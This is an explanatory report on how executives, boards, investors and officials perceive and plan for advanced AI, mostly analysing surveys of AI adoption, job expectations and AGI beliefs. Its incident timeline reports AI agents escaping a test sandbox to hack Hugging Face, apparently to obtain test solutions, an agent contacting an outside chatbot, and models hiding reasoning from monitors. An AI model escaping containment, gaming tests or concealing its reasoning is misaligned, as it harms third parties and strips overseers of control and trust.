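# How business and policy audiences perceive and plan for advanced AI

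## Audiences, time horizons and terms

Business and policy audiences for advanced AI are people outside AI research who decide how organisations buy, fund, use and regulate it. Executives choose which work to hand to software. Directors approve the budget and answer for the risks. Investors set the terms on which AI companies, and the companies AI might displace, can raise money. Legislators write statutes and regulators apply them. National security staff prepare for attacks and for rival states. Government planners work years ahead on schools, taxes, electricity and public services. "Advanced AI" covers both the tools these audiences already use and more capable systems, up to those that would match or surpass humans in every field.

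AI researchers know the technology better than most business and policy decision-makers do, but a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 cannot cancel a company's office lease or amend a pension law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted largely by language models and checked by the researchers, treats a forecast as one input to a decision, alongside the decision-maker's values, limited options, legal and financial constraints, and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist who expect human-level AI by the same date may therefore respond quite differently.

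An insurer's chief executive might tell an interviewer that she expects artificial general intelligence by 2031, while the company's budget runs to the end of 2029 and funds software that reads claims forms. Whether the company takes the prospect seriously depends on what she means by "artificial general intelligence" and on whether one looks at the interview or the budget.

### Terms

The plans in the table are illustrations, not records of real ones.

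| Term | Meaning | A business plan | A policy plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term deployment | The use of existing AI, or AI expected within about three years, in a firm or public body | The insurer buys claims-reading software and retrains the staff who check it | A tax office tries out a chatbot and limits the records it can open |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI at human level across all or nearly all intellectual work | The insurer works out which offices and outsourcing contracts it could leave early | A labour ministry drafts income support for a sudden fall in office employment |
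| Transformative AI | AI that would change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did | A pension fund tests its portfolio against growth several times today's rate | A finance ministry models a tax base that depends far less on wages |
| Superintelligence | AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains | An AI developer fixes the conditions under which it would stop training a model | Two governments negotiate limits on training and ways to check them |

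AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI describes its effects on the world, and the capability and the effects can come years apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into products and from measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months, so the delays may be shorter for software. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

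AGI has several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at human level or above. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored models on ten cognitive abilities taken from psychology, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Wording also affects survey answers considerably. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

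### Forecasts, scenarios and simulation exercises

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or when someone expects it. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that software will settle most of an insurer's claims without staff by 2030. Once the date has passed, anyone can check what happened, and a forecaster who has made many such forecasts has a track record.

A scenario describes a possible future that planners use to test a plan, with or without a probability attached. Suppose an insurer's rival starts settling claims in minutes in the spring of 2028 and cuts its premiums by a fifth. The insurer's directors don't need to agree on how likely this is to ask whether their budget would survive it. In a simulation exercise, people take roles and make decisions as the scenario unfolds. The finance director might play the rival and a lawyer the regulator, while an organiser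 introduces new events. The organiser gets a record of what those people chose under those conditions, but the record isn't evidence that the conditions will arise.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want planners to treat AGI forecasts more like scenarios. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its probability, and that an official given only a 20% probability learns little about whether her actions could change it. This advice is sensible up to a point, but probability still matters when deciding how much to spend, because no budget covers every scenario. The researchers also grant that some inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value.

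### Belief, plan and action

Studies of business and policy audiences measure stated beliefs, plans and actions, which readers easily confuse. Stated beliefs come from surveys, interviews and speeches. Plans appear in strategy papers, budgets, risk registers and national AI strategies. Actions are spending, hiring, dismissals, contracts, statutes and lawsuits.

The insurer's chief executive is consistent, because the date she gives falls after the budget ends. A commitment that outlasts 2031 would better test whether the firm's plans match her forecast. If the firm signs a twelve-year contract for outsourced clerical work with no break clause, she may doubt her own forecast, doubt that AGI would change clerical work much, or have failed to persuade the board. The contract may also just have been cheap. Someone who had only her date for AGI from a survey, or only the contract, could not tell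 which explanation was right.

In November 2026, some American legislators voiced concern about advanced AI that had not yet led to new law. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Representative Greg Casar urged fellow Democrats to make oversight of the laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the next year. A researcher who counted statutes rather than worried legislators would miss this concern.

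People can also act on AI without believing in the larger scenarios. A week earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI because its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The lawsuit relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and did not reveal his view of AGI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he set aside "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety.

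Purchasing records also don't show what business leaders believe about AGI, since a firm can triple its use of a tool while its directors dismiss the idea. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, reports that weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November, against 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. Across 19 types of department, use tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on that department's sort of work, though the correlation was a modest 0.34. These are a seller's figures about its own customers, but they do record behaviour rather than opinion.

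### Panels and convenience samples

Researchers build a representative panel to match a known population, such as all firms in a country. They typically draw firms from a source like a company register, then weight the answers to match the population's mix of firm sizes and industries. A convenience sample consists of people the researchers could reach, such as newsletter subscribers, conference guests or a consultancy's clients. An insurer's chief executive who speaks at AI conferences is far more likely to appear in a convenience sample, and recruiting more people like her would not correct the bias. Weighting corrects only for measured traits, so a sample can match the country by firm size and still contain too many AI enthusiasts. Surveys of AI researchers may have the same problem, since the people who answer may be those most optimistic about the field.

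Convenience samples are useful for studying groups such as cabinet ministers, for whom no standing panel exists. They can also be used in experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages, which can show which message influences the participants more even if they don't represent a wider population. Results from a representative panel depend on what it represents, such as firms or workers. Because most firms are small, the share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of workers whose employers use it.

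### The near-term and long-term debate

Specialists in AI ethics and policy disagreed about time horizons well before 2026. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described an early form of the dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, argued that superintelligence was a grave danger that deserved immediate attention. Many people in AI replied that existing systems were nowhere near superintelligence and already caused harm. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called superintelligence a distraction from real problems. People used "near-term" for issues such as privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, and "long-term" for superhuman systems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

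Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the labels apart. People who used them, they argued, were combining four distinctions:

- capabilities: present systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: effects on society now, or far in the future
- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: effects of any size, or chiefly very large ones

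Each is a matter of degree, and writers shifted between them. One definition in the literature based "near-term" on when a problem arises and "long-term" on how capable the AI is. This left out both the lasting effects of today's systems, for instance on inequality or privacy norms, and the period five to ten years away, when the insurer's leases and contracts expire.

The labels also led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case had never depended on its coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two men actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk today. The same ambiguity affects a survey of executives. A director who calls AGI "a long-term issue" may be forecasting that it is decades away, or she may mean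 that nobody can say anything solid about it or that her firm can do nothing useful yet.

Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the four dimensions are not independent, since anyone who cares most about very large effects has to tolerate speculation. The division into two camps therefore has some basis, though *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) repeats the point that real disagreements do not fall neatly along that line. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a practical solution, the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on their reasons for it. For example, a privacy campaigner and someone who fears superintelligence could both support compulsory incident reports. The dispute continued after this proposal, and Price and Connelly were still arguing the long-term case in *Nature*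 in October 2023, in *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

### AI capability and security incidents to December 2026

Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them, used to count as a long-term concern. In 2026 companies and prosecutors began using such language about systems below superintelligence. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, so anyone who answered a survey before then did not know about it, even if the results were published later.

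- November 2025 to February 2026. Four leading developers released major models within 25 days. In December METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. On 5 February Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models within minutes of each other.
- April to early September 2026. OpenAI brought out three model families, starting with GPT-5.5; its successor GPT-5.6 followed in July, and GPT-6 came at the start of September.
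- 9 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and entered Hugging Face's systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and believe the agent was after the test's reference solutions. Nearly 700 agents coordinated, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*; OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' refusals for the test, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI reported anything.
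- 18 August. OpenAI paused some training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported.
- 16 September. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, described a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data.
- 20 September to 1 October. Another OpenAI agent allegedly left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California says the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected this. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, linked the pause to the escape, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents probing government websites. Later in October OpenAI came out for training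 its leading models without internet access; Anthropic doubts that developers can simulate complex web research faithfully offline.
- 9 to 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google three Gemini 4 models and OpenAI GPT-6.2, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).
- 16 November. California sued. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 such incidents public. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem.
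- 24 November. Mills, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, reported that both companies held unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, though none yet surpassed people in virtually every field. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning from human monitors.
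- 30 November. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules, and Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, notes that both pointed to their companies' own recent decisions to hold models back.

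## Surveys of executives and company boards

Consultancies that sell advice about AI run many of the best-known surveys of executives on the subject. Central banks don't sell such advice, and a few of them have surveyed the same panels of executives about sales and staff for years. At the end of 2025, three central banks and an Australian university asked their panels the same set of questions about AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper revised in March, pools the answers of nearly 6,000 senior executives. These answers are good evidence of what executives expect AI to do inside their own companies, but much weaker evidence of what they think about AGI.

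### Four panels of firms

- United States. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta set up its monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty in 2014 and recruits firms from every region, industry and size class. Executives answered the AI questions in November 2025.
- United Kingdom. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which began in 2016, samples at random from firms with at least ten employees. Its members answered between November 2025 and January 2026.
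- Germany. The Bundesbank draws its online panel from the national business register. About 2,500 firms answered in January 2026.
- Australia. Macquarie University started its Business Outlook Scenarios Survey only in 2024. Executives from 602 firms answered between 1 and 8 December 2025.

Recruiters phoned the American and British executives to confirm their jobs and employers before adding them to the panels. Neither panel pays its members, who answer to keep up a relationship with the central bank, to see the results and perhaps out of civic duty. Payment can attract impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite research finding that as many as 80% of respondents to some paid online surveys were not in the group the researchers wanted.

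Over roughly ten years, the growth reported by members of the American and British panels rose and fell with national output and employment, and firms that forecast faster growth for the coming year tended to grow faster. But those were ordinary business forecasts, and nobody knows yet whether the same people can predict the effects of AI over three years.

### Use of AI and effects so far

Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI. The most common use was generating text with large language models, at 41% of firms. About 30% used machine learning to process data, and a similar share used AI to create visual content. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and firms with older directors were less likely to. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

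The US Census Bureau's business survey put AI adoption at 18% of American businesses in December 2025, against 78% in the Atlanta Fed's panel a month earlier. Part of the gap arises because Yotzov and colleagues weighted firms by employment in every country but Australia, so a company with 1,000 staff counts for far more than one with ten. Weighting by employment raised the Census Bureau's own figure in February 2024 from 5% to 9%. Much of the rest is probably due to the survey question. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies that ran from chatbots to robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as an adopter if it ticked any of them.

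The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In a typical working week, about 28% did not use it, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Chief executives used it more than finance directors. In Britain the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours during 2025. An executive who uses a chatbot for an hour a week may understand how it helps with the firm's correspondence, but has had little chance to watch an AI agent work through a long task.

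About nine in ten respondents said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and about the same share reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. In a version of the paper posted in July 2026, Yotzov and colleagues instead write that "more than 80 percent" of firms saw no effect on either. The figures are compatible, because if 90% saw no effect on jobs and 89% saw none on productivity, between 79% and 89% must have seen no effect on either.

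### Expectations for the next three years

On average, executives predicted that over the following three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The expected productivity gain was about five times the gain they reported for the previous three years. All figures in the table except those in the first row are cumulative effects that executives attributed to AI.

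| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
| Employment, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
| Productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
| Employment, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |
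| Output, next three years | +1.06% | +0.50% | +0.81% | +0.96% | +0.76% |

In the last column, Yotzov and colleagues weighted the four countries by number of responses, so the most weight went to the German panel, whose members expected very little effect. They translate the 0.7% fall in employment into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. That number would probably be higher if American answers counted in proportion to the American workforce.

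British executives who expected job cuts said roughly two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving. Between February and April 2025, the British panel expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, the expected reduction had grown to 1.4%.

The 1.4% productivity gain that executives expected from AI over three years comes to about 0.46% a year, and the American figure of 2.25% comes to about 0.74% a year. Either would be welcome in economies whose productivity has grown slowly for a long time. Writers on "explosive growth", the idea that AI could make economies grow many times faster than they do today, often use output growth of 30% a year as a benchmark. At that rate, output would grow by about 120% over three years. The executives expected AI to add only 0.8% to output over the same period, or about a quarter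 of a percent a year. Their estimate covers only what AI would add, but including ordinary growth of two or three percent a year would hardly narrow the gap.

However, the survey could not have detected explosive growth even if executives expected it. Executives chose among five answers: a large or small increase, a large or small decrease, or no effect. The boundary between small and large was 5%, so someone who expected sales per employee to double would have given the same answer as someone who expected a 6% rise. The researchers counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. Even if every executive had chosen the top answer, the average would have been 7.5% over three years, or 2.4% a year.

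This matters for the average, because 12% chose the top answer on productivity. If each of them expected a 50% gain, the true average would be about 6.5% rather than 1.4%. The median answer would still be no effect, since 60% expected no effect on productivity and 63% expected none on employment.

### Why the answers reveal little about AGI

The question was about the executive's own firm over three years, up to about the end of 2028. An insurer's chief executive who expects AGI in 2031 could therefore have ticked "no effect". So could a colleague who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks the claims department would need several more years to reorganise.

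Asking executives only about their own firm leaves out the effects of other firms adopting AI. A director may believe that a new company with hardly any staff will take most of her customers. She could not report this, because the researchers asked how adopting AI would affect her business, not how a rival's adoption would. A rival that did not exist yet would also be missing from the sample. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their estimates exclude new firms and any jobs they create, as well as jobs that might follow from higher incomes across the economy.

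An optimistic answer is equally hard to interpret. An executive who predicts a 6% rise in sales per employee may be basing that on a good demonstration of software that reads claims forms rather than on any opinion about AGI.

Most of these executives did not expect AI to have any measurable effect on their own firm's productivity by the end of 2028. If many of them privately expected AGI before then, they probably also expected it to affect their business slowly.

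### Executives and employees

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 people in a monthly survey of working-age US residents. Employees predicted that AI would increase employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years. The paper's abstract compares this with the 0.7% cut that executives predicted, but that figure covers executives in four countries. American executives alone expected a cut of 1.2%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a short summary of the paper. The gap between employees and executives is therefore about half a percentage point wider when both groups are in the US.

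American executives also expected a larger productivity gain than employees did, 2.25% compared with 0.9%. The two groups used AI for similar amounts of time, 1.7 hours a week for executives and 1.8 for employees, so experience with the tools is unlikely to explain the difference. Executives know more about the hiring budget, and they may also find it easier to predict that the company will need fewer people when their own jobs are not at risk.

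### BCG's surveys of chief executives and directors

*Inside the C-suite*, a web page branded by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reports that 23% of 582 business leaders said they would replace workers with AI without hesitation if it made financial sense. BCG sells advice on AI, and the page also offers "an expert AI strategy consulting team". Because BCG benefits when executives conclude that they should spend more and move faster, the choice and wording of its questions deserve some attention, though there is no need to suspect it of misreporting answers.

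BCG's AI Radar, published in January 2026 as *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead*, is the larger of the firm's two surveys of company leaders that year. It covers 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The slides give no fieldwork dates or recruitment method, so it is safest to treat the respondents as a convenience sample.

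These executives expected to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% the year before. BCG asked what they would do if the spending produced no financial benefit within 12 months. Seventy percent said they would keep going or change strategy, 24% would add resources and 6% would pull back. Half of the chief executives believed their own jobs depended on getting AI right. Confidence that AI would pay off varied by country, from 44% of chief executives in the UK to 76% in India. In the UK, 26% felt under pressure to act or fall behind, compared with 3% in India.

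The CFO Survey, a noncommercial quarterly panel of finance chiefs run by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, also found widespread investment in AI. It collected 603 responses in a round that closed on 16 December 2025, and the researchers added 145 from professional networks and Duke alumni. Nearly 60% of firms had invested in AI in 2025 and more than 80% expected to in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). Only about half of small firms had invested in 2025.

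One of BCG's findings is circular. BCG used a statistical procedure to sort the 640 chief executives into three types, based on factors including how much they invested, how many staff they had retrained and how confident they were that the strategy would pay off. It calls the most committed type, about 15% of the total, Trailblazers. It then reports that Trailblazers invest more, retrain more staff and feel more confident, and urges other chief executives to do the same. The slides' only evidence on whether Trailblazers' companies earn more from AI is two client stories.

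The AI Radar does contain two questions with a longer horizon. Some 90% of the chief executives believed that AI would significantly transform "what success looks like" by 2028. About six in ten agreed that, by 2030, more than half the roles in their organisation, including those at the top, would be "gone or transformed by AI". Some respondents may have been forecasting upheaval, but an insurer could agree with the statement whether she expects her claims clerks to spend their days checking software output or expects to have no claims clerks. Gartner, which sells technology research and advice, reported a similarly broad category in its survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders. In that survey, 80% expected AI to force a "high to medium" degree of change in what their companies are able to do, according to Kaohoon International's *80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability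 Overhauls*.

BCG also asked which three AI risks worried respondents most. Data privacy and cybersecurity came first, at 53%, and "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" second, at 41%. The second phrase could cover either an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment or a lender that can't explain why its software refused a mortgage. Concern about both risks had fallen since the previous year, by 12 and 7 percentage points respectively.

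The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports, using BCG data, that chief executives who understand AI better are more convinced it will displace staff in their own organisations. Understanding AI may lead to this conviction, or people who already expect disruption may make more effort to learn about AI.

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, three-quarters of them at private companies. Disagreement between the two groups can decide whether a long-range plan gets funded. According to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*, about 61% of chief executives said their boards were rushing AI. More than half wanted directors to learn the difference between headlines about AI and reality, and over a third thought their boards overestimated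 how much human work AI could replace. One director, by contrast, wanted chief executives to "dream for the future" and be ready to change the whole business model.

BCG attributes the boards' impatience partly to ignorance, because directors who were uncertain of their own AI knowledge were more likely to think the company was moving too slowly. The evidence for this is thin. Three-quarters of directors rated their knowledge as equal to or better than their peers', and apparently only 2% described themselves as uncertain, which would be five or six people. BCG's percentages for the uncertain group are 40, 20 and 40, which is consistent with five directors splitting two, one and two.

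### Board reviews and planning horizons

*Corporate Board Member*, a magazine for directors, reports on a survey of 109 chief executives and board members at American companies in early April 2026. Its publisher, Chief Executive Group, ran the survey with the Long-Term Stock Exchange. Both have something to gain, since the publisher sells events, including an "AI Leadership Forum", and the exchange exists to promote long-term thinking in companies. The exchange would therefore like to find that long-term planners do better.

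In Corporate Board Member's *CEO-Board Survey Finds Big Workforce Changes Ahead Due To AI*, 52% of responding directors said that their boards reviewed AI strategy and risks every quarter. Another 17% reported continuous review, and 13% reported no formal review. A third of companies with revenue under $100 million had no formal review, compared with 6% of those with $1 billion or more. Only about one in five respondents was very or extremely confident in their company's ability to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. The frequency of reviews does not show what they cover, and a board can spend every quarterly review on software licences and data protection.

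Unusually, the survey also asked about planning horizons. Among respondents whose companies had strategies covering six years or more, 89% said that AI spending was in addition to other long-term priorities rather than in place of them, compared with 62% of those with shorter horizons. A third of the long-range planners expected AI to shrink the workforce within five years, compared with 55% of the others. Michelle Greene of the Long-Term Stock Exchange takes this as a sign that a longer view helps companies capture value and manage risk.

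The published percentages suggest that the long-range group was tiny. Across all respondents, 53% expected a smaller workforce in five years, compared with 33% of the long-range group and 55% of the rest. Those figures fit together only if the long-range group was about a tenth of the total. It may have had nine respondents, since eight out of nine is 89% and three out of nine is 33%. If so, two people changing their minds would have removed most of the difference on jobs. The more useful finding may be that around nine in ten of these companies seem to plan no more than five years ahead.

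The Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026) reports that chief executives spend half of their planning time on matters less than a year away. The forum, which is part of a management consultancy, conducted the underlying survey with the New York Stock Exchange. An executive who plans this way could hold firm views about 2035 and never have occasion to act on them.

### Forecasts of job cuts

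Nearly every survey of executives includes a question about jobs, and the answers depend on who is asked and over what period. Early in 2026, the accountancy and consulting firm KPMG, which sells AI advice, surveyed chief executives of large American companies. Only 9% planned to cut their workforce that year because of AI, and 55% expected to hire more people because of it, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). McKinsey, another consultancy with a large AI practice, received 1,719 responses from 97 countries to an online survey it ran between 4 May and 8 June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The resulting study, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 39% expected AI to reduce staff numbers within a year.

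| Source | Respondents | When asked | Period | Expect AI to reduce staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | Three years | 26% |
| Axios | Chief executives of large US companies | Early 2026 | 2026 | 9% |
| Corporate Board Member | US chief executives and directors | April 2026 | One, three and five years | 16%, 43% and 53% |
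| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff at all levels where the organisation uses AI | May to June 2026 | One year | 39% |

McKinsey's one-year figure is higher than the central banks' three-year figure. McKinsey surveyed middle managers and junior staff as well as executives, and put this question only to people whose organisations already used AI. KPMG's respondents were reporting plans that they would have to carry out themselves. A survey by the consultancy Mercer widens the range further. The Next Web reports that virtually all of the 825 senior leaders surveyed expected at least some AI-driven reduction within two years, a condition that a large company can easily meet.

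McKinsey's survey is especially useful because it covers the same subject every year. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, 14% reported that it had. To check whether a change in the sample could explain the gap, Tinkoff and colleagues looked separately at the 552 people who answered both times and found the same pattern. Even so, the share of respondents expecting a reduction over the next year rose to 39%.

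Chief executives also expected AI to drive growth sooner than it did. In a 2024 survey by IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, 49% expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reports that only 10% of the 2,000 chief executives surveyed by IBM and Oxford Economics between February and April 2026 said that advanced AI was mainly driving growth. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but wording alone does not easily explain such a large drop.

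Many companies plan to spend more on AI despite limited returns so far. In October and November 2025, the advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that 68% of the chief executives planned to increase spending on AI, although fewer than half of their current AI projects had earned a return. McKinsey found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some operating profit to AI in 2026, about the same as a year earlier, while 60% expected their organisations to invest more in it.

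These forecasting errors are a reason to discount executives' predictions for the next one to three years, but they don't show that executives overestimate advanced AI. A company can be too slow to cut jobs with current tools and still be unprepared for much better ones. Executives whose predictions for 2026 were too high may still underestimate AI's effects in 2030.

### Direct questions about AGI and extinction

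In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld held a poll at an online summit of 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 8% said AI could destroy humanity within five years and 34% within ten, a combined 42%. The other 58% said that it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The summit was invitation-only (Fortune, 2023), so the result describes only executives whom Sonnenfeld's institute had chosen to invite.

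It is also hard to tell from the answers how concerned the executives were. An executive who thinks the chance is one in a million can agree that AI "could" destroy humanity as readily as one who thinks it is one in three. None of the reported answers fits someone who thinks the danger is real but thirty years away. Sonnenfeld separately asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe, and 58% said no. If the same 119 people answered both questions, at least 16% of them must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated, perhaps because they had a smaller catastrophe in mind.

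The poll came a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and news coverage of it probably influenced the answers. The poll reflects the mood among some prominent chief executives in one month of 2023, so it is not good evidence of what business leaders think in 2026.

The business school INSEAD asked its alumni about AGI, apparently in July and August 2023. It defined AGI as software with human-like intelligence and capabilities, and asked when, if ever, large technology companies would develop it.

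| Expected arrival of AGI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 8% |
| 2 to 5 years | 23% |
| 5 to 10 years | 27% |
| 10 to 20 years | 18% |
| More than 20 years | 12% |

Of the INSEAD alumni who responded, 58% expected AGI within ten years, by the summer of 2033, and 31% within five. If these alumni were typical of senior managers, then belief in fairly early AGI was already common in business in 2023, and disbelief does not explain companies' short-term plans. But they may well not have been typical. INSEAD wrote to 62,870 people and 1,207 replied, under 2%, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented, although INSEAD's *What Business Leaders Really Think About Generative AI* describes the results as "statistically significant". INSEAD also makes its money by teaching executives, for whom AI is a popular subject.

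The same alumni were not especially alarmed. When asked about their concerns, 82% chose misuse of AI by people and only 30% chose AI outsmarting humans. Managers can evidently expect human-level AI within a decade and still see it mainly as a tool that people might misuse.

Few recent surveys of executives and boards report views on AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. BCG's two surveys and Corporate Board Member's report no answers on these subjects, and Yotzov and colleagues did not ask about them. The sponsors have little commercial reason to raise them, since a client can buy advice on deploying agents this year but not on what to do about superintelligence. The available answers on jobs and spending are also older than they look. Even McKinsey's fieldwork, which was later than that of BCG, IBM or the central banks, ended on 8 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in.

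## Surveys of officials, legislators and national security staff

Researchers have surveyed politicians about AI far less often than they have surveyed executives. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. The paper's own survey was broader and happened to run both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The answers are too old to show what officials believe in 2026, but they show how elected politicians' views changed in the year AI became a prominent political subject.

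### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials in the US, drew random samples of people elected to run counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Of these, 524 completed the survey in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. CivicPulse drew a new sample the second time, so the results can show changes in the views of officials as a group, but not of individuals. About 57% were Republicans and 36% Democrats, counting independents who leaned towards a party. About six in ten of those who gave their age were over 60. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection.

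| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that the government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

In 2022, optimists and pessimists about the rest of the century were almost equal in number. A year later there were five pessimists for every two optimists.

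A change in the party mix cannot explain the rise in support for regulation, because Republicans, who were less supportive of it, made up slightly more of the second sample. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out influences other than ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, because every official in the country had lived through the same twelve months, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Those months also brought GPT-4, chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and popular image generators.

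Support rose by 25 percentage points among Republicans and by nine among Democrats. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and support among Democrats had less room to grow, so this is only tentative evidence that the parties are converging.

Before answering the question about 2100, a randomly chosen group read a reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive in that year. The reminder made no significant difference to the answers.

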